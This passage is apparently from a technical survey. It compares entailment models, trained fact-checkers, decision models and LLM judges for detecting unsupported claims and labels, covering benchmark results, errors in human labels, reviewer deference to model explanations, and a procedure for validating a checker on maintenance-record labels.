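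How the record is split also matters. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) split documents by structure instead of at fixed lengths. With one checker, this raised the AUC-ROC from 0.787 to 0.852 on scientific papers and from 0.832 to 0.875 on government reports, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.448 on sets of news articles. The average over five kinds of text barely changed. Operational records often have clear divisions, such as headings or dated entries. Splitting at these and repeating the heading in each chunk would solve the problem in the turbine example, because the second chunk would name the turbine and the brake.

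A later correction is more dangerous, because the best-chunk method accepts the outdated label with high confidence. This affects current tools such as *Enoki*, which keeps only the highest entailment score. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tracked support and contradiction separately on a question-answering benchmark. The system caught every planted contradiction but wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound cases. HallDetect's subtraction should catch "Leak at cooler" because it also counts contradiction. But it could also flag the correct label, "Leak at pump", because the first chunk seems to contradict it and the subtraction ignores the order of the entries. If a label has both strong support and a strong contradiction, a person should read the two passages in order.

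Totals and comparisons require combining facts. In the third example, the label "Two pads replaced this year" passes when checked against the best chunk, but the correct total of four would fail. *StepGap* (2026), which checks the steps in answers to complex questions, had a similar problem with questions such as which of two people died later. The NLI model often returned "neutral" for a correct conclusion because it processed each piece of evidence separately. It is safer to extract the individual values and have a program add or compare them.

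A claim that something is absent, such as "No leaks found", depends on the whole record, so a single chunk can disprove it but can't establish it. The test should instead run the positive statement, "There was a leak", on every chunk. If any chunk entails that statement, a person should review the label. If none does, the label is still only as reliable as the record is complete, since a report may not mention leaks because nobody looked for them.

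### What longer-context checkers change

Newer checkers can read much more at once, so they can in principle combine distant passages and notice corrections. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended a small model's input limit to 32,000 tokens. The model marks each word of a text as supported or hallucinated, rather than performing NLI. They tested it on 337 texts about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, with planted hallucinations in half of the texts. Its recall was 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a model limited to 8,000 tokens, which had to truncate 95% of the documents.

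A strict test of support should flag more claims when truncation removes their evidence, but the model with the shorter input limit flagged only 6% of the hallucinations (a recall of 0.06). It seems to have classified claims as supported when it couldn't check them, so truncating records may let hallucinations through.

The longer-context model still missed almost half of the planted hallucinations. On short documents, it was also somewhat worse than an existing 8,000-token model at marking individual words (F1 of 0.53 versus 0.62). A large limit doesn't guarantee that a model can use all the text. When Liu and colleagues tested whether the underlying model could recall a word from earlier in a document, it was reliable up to about 2,000 tokens back but performed poorly beyond 4,000. The model could therefore still miss a correction that appears ten pages after the original entry.

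LLMs that read long texts can have a similar weakness. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested several models on contexts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens that always included the evidence they needed. Accuracy was usually lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, although Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 and then partly recovered. Even when a record fits, giving the checker only the relevant passages may work better, as long as they include any later corrections.

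## Entailment models compared with newer checkers

Newer checkers differ from NLI models in their training and in how much text they can process. Researchers have compared NLI models, specialised checkers and LLMs on the same human-labelled claims in LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark. In November 2026, the best single model had an average balanced accuracy of about 79.5%. On ten of the benchmark's 11 datasets, small NLI models score 10 to 17 points lower, but the best small NLI model comes much closer on the short claims that most resemble labels.

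### The claims in LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as checking whether a given text supports a statement, and the same test applies to a label. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the number of test claims in each dataset, for a total of 29,320. Agarwal (2024), in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, gives average lengths for every dataset except RAGTruth.

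| Dataset | Kind of claim | Test claims | Unsupported | Words in source | Words in claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | LLM responses based on a text | 16,371 | 8% | – | – |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 432 | 25 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 323 | 25 |
| REVEAL | Steps in a chain of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 88 | 9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from LLM answers | 1,566 | 76% | 87 | 11 |
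| ClaimVerify | Answers from search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 1,582 | 19 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Meeting summaries | 772 | 19% | 779 | 20 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Interview summaries | 726 | 24% | 778 | 18 |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 498 | 54 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 324 | 23 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 69% | 88 | 29 |

The leaderboard's overall score is the unweighted mean of balanced accuracy on 11 datasets, so RAGTruth, with 56% of the claims, counts no more than WiCE, with 1%. A single verdict therefore affects the average more when it falls in a small class. Changing the verdict on one of AggreFact-CNN's 57 unsupported claims moves the average by 0.08 points, about 22 times as much as changing the verdict on an unsupported RAGTruth claim.

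Most of these claims are full sentences containing several facts, whereas a label such as "Replace brake pads" contains one. The claims can be tested as written, but a category name must first be turned into a statement. Their sources are mostly ordinary prose, while maintenance notes leave out verbs. REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT come closest to labelling, with claims of about ten words and sources of under 100 words. A high average on the benchmark is a reason to try a checker on labels, but it doesn't predict the checker's error rate on them.

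### Training data made for checking

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) created the benchmark from ten of these datasets. They argue that standard NLI training pairs are too simple for checking what LLMs write. In their example, an LLM writes in a summary that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the source disagrees about labour but accepts the weather excuse, so one of the four facts in the sentence lacks support. A checker has to consider all four facts and combine remarks from different parts of the text.

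AlignScore, an earlier checker, has a broader training set than an NLI model. It learned from 4.7 million examples of seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase. For their own checker, MiniCheck, Tang, Laban and Durrett made 14,000 harder examples. One of their two methods works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
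3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences and therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If the remaining material no longer supports the fact, the new document becomes an example of missing support.

The same claim appears with documents that support it and documents that don't, so a model can't learn to predict the verdict from the claim's wording alone, as it can from MultiNLI. In the unsupported examples made this way, the document lacks a fact stated in the claim rather than contradicting it. That should help with checking the output of current LLMs, whose errors are mostly plausible additions.

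The following table gives average balanced accuracy over the ten original datasets. The first six results are from Tang, Laban and Durrett. The last three are averages of the scores that Hobbs and Hinson list for each dataset, excluding RAGTruth. The two groups should be comparable, because the current benchmark has 12,949 claims outside RAGTruth and the original had about 13,000.

| Checker | Type | Parameters | Average |
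|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | NLI model | 11 billion | 61.0 |
| FT5-ANLI-L | NLI model | 770 million | 61.4 |
| SummaC-ZS | NLI model comparing sentence pairs | 60 million | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | Trained on seven tasks | 355 million | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Trained for checking | 770 million | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | Undisclosed | 75.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | Undisclosed | 77.9 |
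| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 27 billion | 78.4 |
| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | – | 78.7 |

FT5-ANLI-L and MiniCheck-FT5 use the same underlying language model, so the 13-point gap between them comes from training. FT5-ANLI-L was trained on 163,000 Adversarial NLI pairs. MiniCheck-FT5 was trained on 21,000 of those pairs, chosen because earlier models had misclassified them, plus the 14,000 synthetic examples. A DeBERTa version of MiniCheck scored 72.6, so someone who already runs a DeBERTa NLI model could try a better checker with little change to their setup.

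### Decision models

An LLM judge such as GPT-4 writes its verdict as text. The decision models that several companies released in 2026 instead take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer without generating any text. In an example from *GLiDE* (2026), the text describes a parcel that arrived damaged, and the question is what the support agent should do next. The output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for passing the case on and 0.04 for asking for more information.

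The model described in *Beveridge* (2026) accepts questions that call for a yes or no, a choice between named options with written criteria, or a level on an ordered scale. To test a label, one could ask "Does this record support the label 'Replace brake pads'?" and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a common design for decision models, in which the program gives each option a code, such as a letter, and runs a language model once over the text, question and options. It then applies softmax, which NLI models also use, to the model's raw scores for those codes. A decision model divides all the probability among the options, whereas an ordinary LLM can also assign some to text that isn't on the list, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out. Some developers also train for calibration, so that answers with a probability of 0.8 should be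 right about 80% of the time.

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) lists NLI classifiers among the predecessors of this design. An NLI model answers one fixed question with three fixed options, while a decision model accepts new questions and options with each request. That could help with a category like "Inspection" in the turbine archive, because the criterion can include the category's definition, a check without immediate repair.

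Wording can still change the result. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment on Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, in which swapping the names "yes" and "no" between two criteria lowered its AUC from 0.815 to 0.581. They reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release in September 2026 and found no evidence that reading probabilities directly makes a model more accurate. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost. On ContractNLI, which tests whether contracts support given statements, Jev got 77.4% right, compared with 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

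### The leaderboard in November 2026

When Hobbs and Hinson checked the leaderboard on 15 November 2026, the five best single models were all decision models: nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs (79.5), Clef from Cloudflare (79.0), Decider v1.2 from Perplexity (78.7), Jev 1.13.0 (78.7) and d1-ultra from Liquid AI (78.5).

Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, which their company sells, scored 79.51. It queries two decision models about each part of a claim, and adds a general-purpose LLM unless both are confident that the claim is supported. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the three models agree on it.

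GauntletScore is level with nimble-v4-max. It leads by only 0.06 points, and the 95% confidence interval for its result is 78.47 to 80.53. Changing one verdict on an unsupported AggreFact-CNN claim would move the score by more than that lead. Hobbs and Hinson finalized the system before running it once on the test set, and they published every verdict, so others can recalculate the score. They kept the code and the names of the three models secret, so nobody else can rerun the system.

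The results for each dataset are more informative than the averages:

| Dataset | SummaC-ZS | MiniCheck-FT5 | nimble-v4-max | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 85.3 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 75.2 | 74.7 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 69.5 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| ClaimVerify | 69.7 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| ExpertQA | 55.2 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| LFQA | 77.6 | 85.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
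| TofuEval-MeetB | 71.0 | 77.3 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 51.1 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 61.5 | 74.3 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| WiCE | 62.8 | 72.2 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| RAGTruth | – | – | 90.5 | 87.8 |

On REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, the two datasets with the shortest claims, SummaC-ZS scores only four to five points below nimble-v4-max, although it has 60 million parameters and nimble-v4-max has 27 billion. On WiCE, where the sources are just as short but the claims are about three times as long, it scores 24 points lower. This suggests that NLI models do worse on claims that contain several facts than on short ones, which is encouraging for using them to check labels.

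The pattern has exceptions. The gap is also small on TofuEval-MediaS, which has long sources and medium-length claims. When Tang, Laban and Durrett split the claims into single facts, the average for SummaC-ZS rose by only 1.2 points, so the number of facts per claim can't be the whole explanation. No checker does well on ExpertQA, possibly as much because of its labels as because of the checkers.

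Combining models also helps less on short texts. GauntletScore beat each of its two decision models by less than one point on sources under 200 words, and by about three points on sources of 800 words or more. For a typical maintenance note, one decision model would probably do nearly as well as the combination.

### Similar averages, different mistakes

A checker that misses many unsupported claims can still get a good balanced accuracy by raising few false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with its three component models on a sample of 2,992 claims. The percentages are averages over the 11 datasets:

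| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 67.8 | 10.5 | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 66.6 | 11.0 | 77.8 |
| General-purpose LLM | 79.5 | 20.3 | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | 77.5 | 17.5 | 80.0 |

If 100 of 1,000 labels were unsupported, decision model A would flag about 68 of them at these rates, along with 95 supported labels. The LLM would flag about 80, along with 183 supported labels. Their balanced accuracies, 78.7% and 79.6%, do not show this difference. A reviewer with little time might prefer model A, while someone preparing a safety report should prefer the LLM.

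The checkers also fail on different material. AggreFact-CNN's claims are long summaries, often with a single wrong detail, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity. Decision model A caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time. Its strictness was a disadvantage on WiCE, where it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for model A, because it rejected fair paraphrases and claims with trivial details missing.

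GauntletScore also has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Of the 136 verdicts this rule determined, 107 were false alarms. Comparing numbers is evidently riskier in free prose than in a record with named fields.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a similar contrast between Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. The models' average balanced accuracies were 73.3% and 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only 14.1%.

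A checker that returns probabilities can be made stricter by keeping only its most confident verdicts. When Do Rosario and Atef did this with Jev, they kept verdicts on 35% of the claims, and Jev accepted 2.1% of the unsupported claims among them. The other 65% then need another checker or a person. Jev's probabilities were also only roughly calibrated. Among claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were. Do Rosario and Atef couldn't filter GPT-6 Astra's verdicts this way because its provider doesn't reveal probabilities.

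### Guiding a model through the check

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, tested whether LLMs check claims better when they follow prescribed steps. Their prompt tells the model to:

1. Split the claim into smaller claims.
2. Look in the source for evidence that supports or contradicts each one.
3. Classify each one as entailed, contradicted or neutral.
4. Accept the whole claim only if every part is entailed.

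In their example, the claim is that charity can be wrong when people give with the wrong intentions and when it perpetuates dependency. The source supports one part but does not settle the other, so the whole claim counts as unsupported. This is the same strict rule as taking the minimum score across the sentences of a description.

On claims from ClaimVerify, LFQA and TofuEval-MediaS, four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were 3.8 points more accurate on average with the prompt than with a plain request for a verdict. Four ordinary LLMs gained 1.9 points on average, though all four did worse on the interview summaries in TofuEval-MediaS. Among the reasoning models, o4-mini improved from 73.2% to 80.2% on ClaimVerify, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.8% to 84.0% on LFQA.

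The two reasoning models with the lowest starting accuracy gained the most, so the stronger models of late 2026 may gain less. More reasoning doesn't always help much either. When Do Rosario and Atef raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose by only 0.3 points, although their prompt didn't ask for any particular steps.

The steps also produce a list of the label's parts, with the evidence and verdict for each, so a reviewer can see at once that the record supports "Replace brake pads" but not "caused by overheating". A label with a single claim can't be split, so any gain would have to come from looking for evidence.

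### Cost, repeat runs and explanations

Small checkers are cheap to run. In 2024, running MiniCheck-FT5 on the original benchmark cost $0.24 in computing time, or about two cents per 1,000 claims. FT5-ANLI-L, the NLI model of the same size, cost the same, and GPT-4 cost $107. Do Rosario and Atef calculated that checking 1,000 claims costs about five cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra, a 187-fold difference.

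Whether this matters depends on the number of labels. At those prices, testing one label for each of the 16,316 turbine records would cost less than a dollar with Jev and about $146 with GPT-6 Astra. The actual costs would probably be lower because the records are so short. Testing 10.8 million values, as many as in the study of species traits, would cost about $500 with Jev and about $96,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

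A small model on one's own computer also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a hosted model. A hosted model can also return different outputs for identical requests. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which 4 of Jev's 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated the run. Such changes would rarely matter for an overall rate but could matter for an audit trail.

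Even when a checker's weights can be downloaded, others may not get the published results. Do Rosario and Atef tried to include a version of MiniCheck but dropped it because it scored far below the other checkers, and they couldn't tell whether their own setup was the cause. Eliav and colleagues report 55.6% accuracy for MiniCheck on LFQA, where Tang, Laban and Durrett report a balanced accuracy of 85.2% for MiniCheck-FT5. The samples and measures differ, but a gap of 30 points suggests that the setups do too. Reproducing a published score is a sensible first step for anyone installing such a checker.

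NLI models and decision models don't explain their verdicts. An LLM can write an explanation, but Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, cite evidence that people shown a convincing but wrong explanation judged claims worse than people shown none. Showing people retrieved passages was safer. A reviewer should therefore see the relevant passage of the record next to the label, whichever checker flagged it.

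### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An LLM that checks its own labels may repeat the misreading that caused an error. Using a different model to check may not solve this, because different models share many mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about one third expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between pairs of accurate models.

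Different checkers also tend to make the same errors. In Do Rosario and Atef's experiment, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, 3.1 times as many as if their errors were independent. Jev accepted 24 of the 28 unsupported claims that GPT-6 Astra accepted. Requiring both models to accept a claim would therefore have let through slightly fewer unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra alone (24 instead of 28, out of 198), but rejected more supported ones (91 instead of 79, out of 297). In a different task, scoring answers against written criteria, Tang and Zheng report that LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors.

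Pavlíček and colleagues also directly tested whether a second opinion helps, using 300 claims with fixed evidence. In their procedure, models propose quotations for and against a claim, and another model, the auditor, judges what each quotation establishes. Using a larger auditor, or one from a different model family, did not make the verdicts more reliable or more independent of a single judge's. The smallest judge got 186 claims right alone, 195 when the procedure could overrule it, and 196 when it instead voted five times with the evidence in a different order each time.

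These studies don't establish how independent a checker is from the LLM that wrote the text. The first compared models answering the same question, and Pavlíček and colleagues note that related work describes pairing a generator with a verifier as untested. A small NLI model trained on human-written pairs has less in common with a current LLM than another LLM does, so it may repeat fewer of the LLM's misreadings, but it also makes more mistakes of its own. MiniCheck is less independent because GPT-4 wrote and judged much of its synthetic training data.

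### A classifier as a measuring instrument

A checker can also measure how often different LLMs add unsupported content. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, has published a leaderboard comparing LLMs in this way since 2023. Each LLM summarises the same articles, and a classifier called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) scores each summary from 0 to 1. An LLM's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that the LLM refuses to summarise, but the leaderboard also reports how many it summarised.

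In November 2025, Vectara replaced the original set of about 1,000 articles because the best models' scores had become too close together. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, including legal, medical and technical texts, and hallucination rates on it were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were all above 10%.

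Newer LLMs haven't consistently done better. In the table of 22 October 2026, which Hobbs and Hinson quote, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Gemini 4 Argon had 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may add more material, or they may write in a style that HHEM flags more often, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

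Vectara's own researchers have documented HHEM's limits. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the open 110-million-parameter version on whole summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 76.6% on summaries by older systems but only 52.6% on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten more recent LLMs. FaithBench is an unfairly hard test for HHEM because FaithBench's creators picked articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed. GPT-4o and o3-mini, tested as ordinary LLM judges, scored no higher than 69% on FaithBench.

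Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. Using o3-mini as the judge and nine annotated summaries per article raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0%. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten LLMs was also closer to the human ranking than the HHEM leaderboard's was, with 6 of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order compared with 16. That comparison used the original leaderboard, so it doesn't show how accurate the rankings on the new articles are.

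The 84% figure excludes summaries that added true information not found in the article, which FaithBench calls "benign". FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 benign summaries. All 84 are unsupported under the strict standard for labels, and including them would lower FaithJudge's detection rate from 81% to 74%.

FaithJudge needs human annotations for every source text, so it suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles better than an archive where each record is new. Annotated labels from similar records might also help a judge, but Tamber and colleagues tested only annotations from the same source text.

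## Comparing automated verdicts with human judgement

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) compared NLI scores with human ratings of LLM-written summaries of clinical trials and found a correlation of only 0.304.

### NLI scores for clinical-trial summaries

Williams took 200 completed trials on cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes from a public registry. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one for healthcare providers, one for patients and one for payers (organisations that decide which treatments to cover). The prompts told the LLMs to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of guessing. A small DeBERTa model then estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each sentence of the 1,800 summaries. Each summary's score was the average of these probabilities across its sentences.

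One person rated 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six criteria, including numerical accuracy, safety information, unsupported claims and selective reporting. Unsupported claims received the lowest average rating, 1.55, followed by numerical accuracy at 2.29.

The rank correlation between the NLI score and the combined human rating was 0.304, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true relationship could be almost absent or fairly strong. This was the best result from three NLI measures, and its p-value of 0.030 would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three. For unsupported claims alone, the correlation was −0.058, with an interval of about −0.33 to 0.22 by the same method, so the sample rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

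Williams explains that a plausible addition can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. This can happen, but an NLI model that works properly should class such an addition as neutral and give it a low entailment score. Mean entailment was also only 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini, so faithful sentences probably scored low too, which would make an invented sentence hard to identify by its score.

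The prompts may have contributed to this. They called for sentences like "The record does not report side effects", but a record that omits side effects doesn't state that it omits them. Averaging also hides single errors, and the combined human rating covered omissions, which this score can't detect.

Williams also tested whether adding research abstracts to the prompt made the summaries more faithful. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125, which is very unlikely to be due to chance with 1,800 pairs of summaries. But this increase doesn't show that the LLMs made fewer unsupported claims, because the score did not track those claims in the human-rated sample.

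### Support and correctness are different questions

Comparing an automated test with human judgement is informative only if both assess the same thing. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) show in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* how badly the results can differ otherwise. Three small LLMs each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator judged whether each of the 900 answers was factually correct. The annotator compared the answer with a short reference answer and could look up anything the reference didn't settle. If the reference was "Paris", the answer "Paris, the capital of France" passed, but "Paris, founded in 1887" failed because the date is false.

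The NLI test instead checked for support, with the reference answer as the premise and the LLM's answer as the hypothesis. It flagged any answer with an entailment probability below 0.5.

Valjakka and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two sets of verdicts would produce by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its own proportion of flags. According to the published figures, the annotator marked 401 of the 900 answers as hallucinated, the NLI test flagged 863, and the verdicts matched on 426, so pₒ is 0.473. pₑ is 0.446 × 0.959 + 0.554 × 0.041, or 0.450, which gives a kappa of about 0.04. For the three LLMs separately, kappa ranged from 0.025 to 0.053. Kappa between two people who independently judged 300 of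 the answers was 0.808.

Nearly all the NLI test's errors were in the same direction, as this table of totals for the three LLMs shows. The table also includes two LLM judges, which Valjakka and colleagues tried with one prompt about support and another about correctness.

| Checker | Question | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Support | 468 | 6 |
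| GPT-5.4 | Support | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 | 58 |

Lowering the NLI threshold to 0.01, the best value for these answers, raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40. Changing the question helped GPT-5.4 far more. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, Valjakka and colleagues varied the question and the prompt layout independently, and the question accounted for most of the difference.

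Nobody labelled the answers for support, so these results don't show that NLI is bad at testing it. The short references were also poor premises, since "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris".

Claude matched the annotator well even when the prompt asked about support, which suggests that it used background knowledge to accept true additions. That counts as good performance here, but a checker that did the same with labels would accept the invented cause of brake wear.

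Annotators can make the same mistake. If the question is "Is this label right?", an engineer who knows that braking wears out pads may approve the cause even if the record doesn't support it. The question should be "Does the record state this, or would a typical reader be justified in inferring it from the record?"

Kappa also depends on how common unsupported labels are. A test with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a kappa of 0.70 if half the labels are unsupported, 0.53 if one in ten are, and 0.12 if one in a hundred are. Detection and false-alarm rates are therefore better than kappa for comparing results from different archives.

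### Errors in the human labels

Human labels contain mistakes, as the WebNLG crowd ratings did, and some cases have no clear answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for both problems in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They reduced the amount of reading in three steps:

1. Four LLMs checked every example and explained their verdicts. In about 40% of the examples, at least one LLM disagreed with the human label.
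2. Three LLM judges assessed the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Only examples that passed all three assessments went forward, which left 344.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each remaining example and decided whether the LLM's explanation was correct and whether the case was debatable.

Two readers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the total) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the LLM was wrong. The decisions were hard, and the readers at first agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so they reviewed many of their disagreements again to rule out careless errors.

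Some of the ambiguity came from missing rules. One type of case depended on whether "1000" is an acceptable rounding of "1000.3". In another, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Labelling instructions can settle such questions by stating how much rounding to allow and what background knowledge to assume.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the nine models. MiniCheck 7B fell from second to fifth, although its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements) rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second as its score increased from 72.7 to 85.4.

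MiniCheck's fall is partly due to how the labels were corrected. People rechecked a label only if an LLM had disputed it, so every correction moved the label towards an LLM's verdict. A wrong label that all four LLMs agreed with stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four LLMs out of the ranking, but other LLMs probably make many of the same mistakes. The researchers warn against applying the combined error and ambiguity rate of about 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced their sample.

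The corrections still make small leads on LLM-AggreFact hard to trust. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21 after correction. The full benchmark has only 57 unsupported claims from that dataset, so a few wrong labels there could change the order of the leading systems.

### When reviewers see a model's explanation

People who recheck labels may also defer to the model that questioned them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 1,835 news summaries from the QAGS-C and SummEval datasets. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted the first unsupported words it found. A case was eligible for review if the two models and the original label did not all agree. Two of the authors reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

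When both models' verdicts differed from the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that LLMs detect subtle errors that the original annotators missed.

The reviewers saw both models' reasons and quotations before deciding. When the two models disagreed, the reviewers chose "hallucinated" in 51 of 57 cases, including all 20 in QAGS-C. A flag comes with specific words and an argument against them, while an acceptance has no quotation to support it. Nobody judged the same cases without the explanations, so it's impossible to tell how much of the change came from better judgement and how much from deference.

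Other parts of the procedure also favoured the models. If the two reviewers couldn't agree, a majority of five labels decided the case, and two of the five came from the models being evaluated. Nobody rechecked cases where both models agreed with the original label, so any shared errors there remained.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of deference. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them an LLM's suggestions. The suggestions made those people more confident but no faster. They often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used the resulting labels to evaluate the LLM, its measured performance rose significantly.

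Choosing themes is more subjective than checking whether a record mentions brake pads, so the effect may be smaller for many labels. It could still be large for ambiguous labels, where reviewers have the most room to defer. Evidence that convincing but wrong explanations mislead fact-checkers also suggests this.

People should therefore judge each label before they see the model's verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their writers, used this order and reports that the LLM found some examples the annotators had overlooked, so it is also useful to show people the verdict afterwards. It is best to keep both judgements, using the blind one to measure the checker and the revised one to correct the dataset.

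### A procedure for checking the checker

The following procedure measures a checker on the labels it will be used for:

1. Write down the question and the rules for rounding, abbreviations and background knowledge. Have two people try them on a few dozen labels and revise anything that causes disagreement.
2. Run the checker on the whole archive. For each type of label, draw a random sample of the flagged labels and another of the accepted ones.
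3. Mix the samples and hide the checker's verdicts, scores and explanations. Have two people judge each label separately, report how often they agree, and then settle the differences.
4. Divide the judged labels into two parts, keeping labels from the same record together. Use one part to choose the threshold.
5. Apply that threshold to the other part without changing it. Report the detection and false-alarm rates for each type of label, with confidence intervals.

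The human-checked sample needs to include accepted labels because false entailments occur only among them. Each sampled label also needs to be weighted by the number of labels it represents. Suppose a checker flags 1,380 of 10,000 labels, and people find 24 unsupported labels in a sample of 100 flagged ones and 4 in a sample of 200 accepted ones. Without weighting, the checker appears to have caught 24 of 28 unsupported labels, or 86%. But each flagged label in the sample represents 13.8 labels in the archive, and each accepted one represents 43.1. The estimated totals are therefore 331 unsupported labels flagged and 172 accepted, which gives a detection rate of about 66%.

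Even this estimate is rough, because it depends on four labels. The 95% interval for the share of accepted labels that are unsupported is about 0.8% to 5.0%, and from that uncertainty alone, the detection rate could be anywhere from 43% to 83%.

Measuring results for each type of label separately takes even more data. If a checker catches 14 of 20 unsupported cause labels, its detection rate is 70%, with an interval of about 48% to 85%. If it catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%. These intervals are valid only if the labels are independent, which they may not be if several come from one record. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem in comments on scientific papers by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single comparisons. The same method works with whole records.

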